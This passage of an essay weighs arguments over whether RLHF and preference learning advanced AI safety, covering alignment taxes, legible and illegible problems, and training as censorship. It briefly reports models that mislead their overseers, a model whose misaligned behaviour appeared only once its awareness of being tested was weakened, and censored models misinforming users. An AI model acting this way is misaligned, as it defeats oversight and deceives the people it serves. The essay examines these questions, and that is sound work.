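Another commenter pointed out that the people Ngo was mainly criticizing had accepted that speeding up AI was bad, other things being equal, but had argued that the benefits outweighed the harm. To show that they were wrong, Ngo would have to weigh the harm against the benefits himself. Ngo replied that he could not do this reliably and was not confident that speeding up AI had been bad for the world. He was confident, however, that people had relied on comparisons with imagined alternatives that nobody could check, and he proposed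 treating such arguments as rationalizations unless the person making them had shown unusual integrity.

His proposal would remove much of the case for RLHF, but also much of the case against it, because the claim that "ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by two months" also depends on a comparison with an imagined alternative. The same commenter suggested a better-defined comparison for alignment, which is how well aligned systems of today's capability would be if the whole safety community had never existed. The commenter thought the community had helped by that measure. This comparison separates safety from speed, although nobody can observe the alternative in this case either.

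### Safety methods that pay for themselves

Marks's reply rests on a more general argument for negative alignment taxes. Developers under commercial pressure are unlikely to use a safety method that makes their products worse or much more expensive. A method that improves the product can spread without laws or persuasion. Safety researchers who want their work to have an effect should therefore look for such methods. Leike and colleagues did so in 2018, and Lightman and colleagues hoped they had found one in process supervision.

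The argument is right about incentives, but companies would find a method that pays for itself without help. One commenter on *What just happened?* drew on the researcher Wei Dai's distinction between legible and illegible safety problems, roughly those that companies and governments can easily recognize and those they can't. Companies have their own reasons to fix legible problems. If safety researchers fix them early, products improve sooner, which leaves less time to work on illegible ones before powerful systems arrive.

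Someone replied that a fault can be obvious enough for a company to work on it without being obvious enough for the world to stop and wait for a solution. Early work on such a fault could still make a difference. The objection gives people who can choose what to work on a reason to prefer problems that no customer complains about, but it doesn't show that profitable safety research is useless.

Another objection is that good behaviour may hide the hard problem. RLHF trains a model to do what looks good to a judge, so it removes the obvious faults first and leaves the ones the judge can't see. Users and regulators may then conclude that developers have the problem under control.

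Christiano answered that researchers can still produce realistic examples of systems that mislead their overseers, by training models without RLHF or with a deliberately weak judge whose mistakes a stronger judge can catch. He argued that without RLHF, companies would have covered the same faults with cruder fixes. He also doubted that leaving the faults in place would force anyone to look for deeper solutions.

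These answers are convincing for researchers who can train and examine their own models, but less so for people who see only the finished product. Even Anthropic's usual tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 until researchers weakened the model's awareness of being tested. A method that improves visible behaviour increases the need for tests that don't rely on that behaviour, but they may bring the developer only expense and delay.

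### Whose preferences?

Ngo also disputes the assumption, shared by both sides so far, that a model which does what its trainers prefer is at least somewhat better for everyone else. He argues that work on "harmless" assistants mixed alignment with ideological control. In an early Anthropic paper, the main examples of harmful behaviour involved gender bias, calling mentally ill people "crazy" and giving opinions on gay marriage. A later paper listed six kinds of harm. Ngo considers three of them ideological, including social bias and offensive language, and says that people often use two others, disinformation and falsehoods, as pretexts for censorship. Only the sixth, leaking personal information, seems to him clearly non-partisan.

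Many people would dispute this classification. A company can have ordinary reasons to stop its chatbot from insulting customers, and a reader of any political view might object to false statements. One commenter suggested that early efforts to stop models from writing pornography were a natural way to test methods that later made instructions for biological weapons harder to get. Ngo himself says it is hard to trace the political biases he sees in current models to particular people or techniques.

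His point does not depend on the examples, because preference learning works the same way whether raters mark down bomb-making instructions or criticism of a government. The reward model learns to predict either preference, and training makes the marked-down answers rarer. The same is true of DPO, and a probe can detect forbidden opinions as well as deception if someone supplies examples of them. Better methods therefore give more control to whoever chooses the training data.

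Censorship is a different failure from losing sight of alignment's original question. A model that obeys a censor is aligned with the censor, even in the original sense. It may be safer in one respect, since it is less likely to escape its developer's control, but the people it misinforms are worse off. They also can't tell from a refusal alone whether the developer was trying to prevent an attack or suppress an argument. To find out, they would need to see the developer's instructions to its raters.
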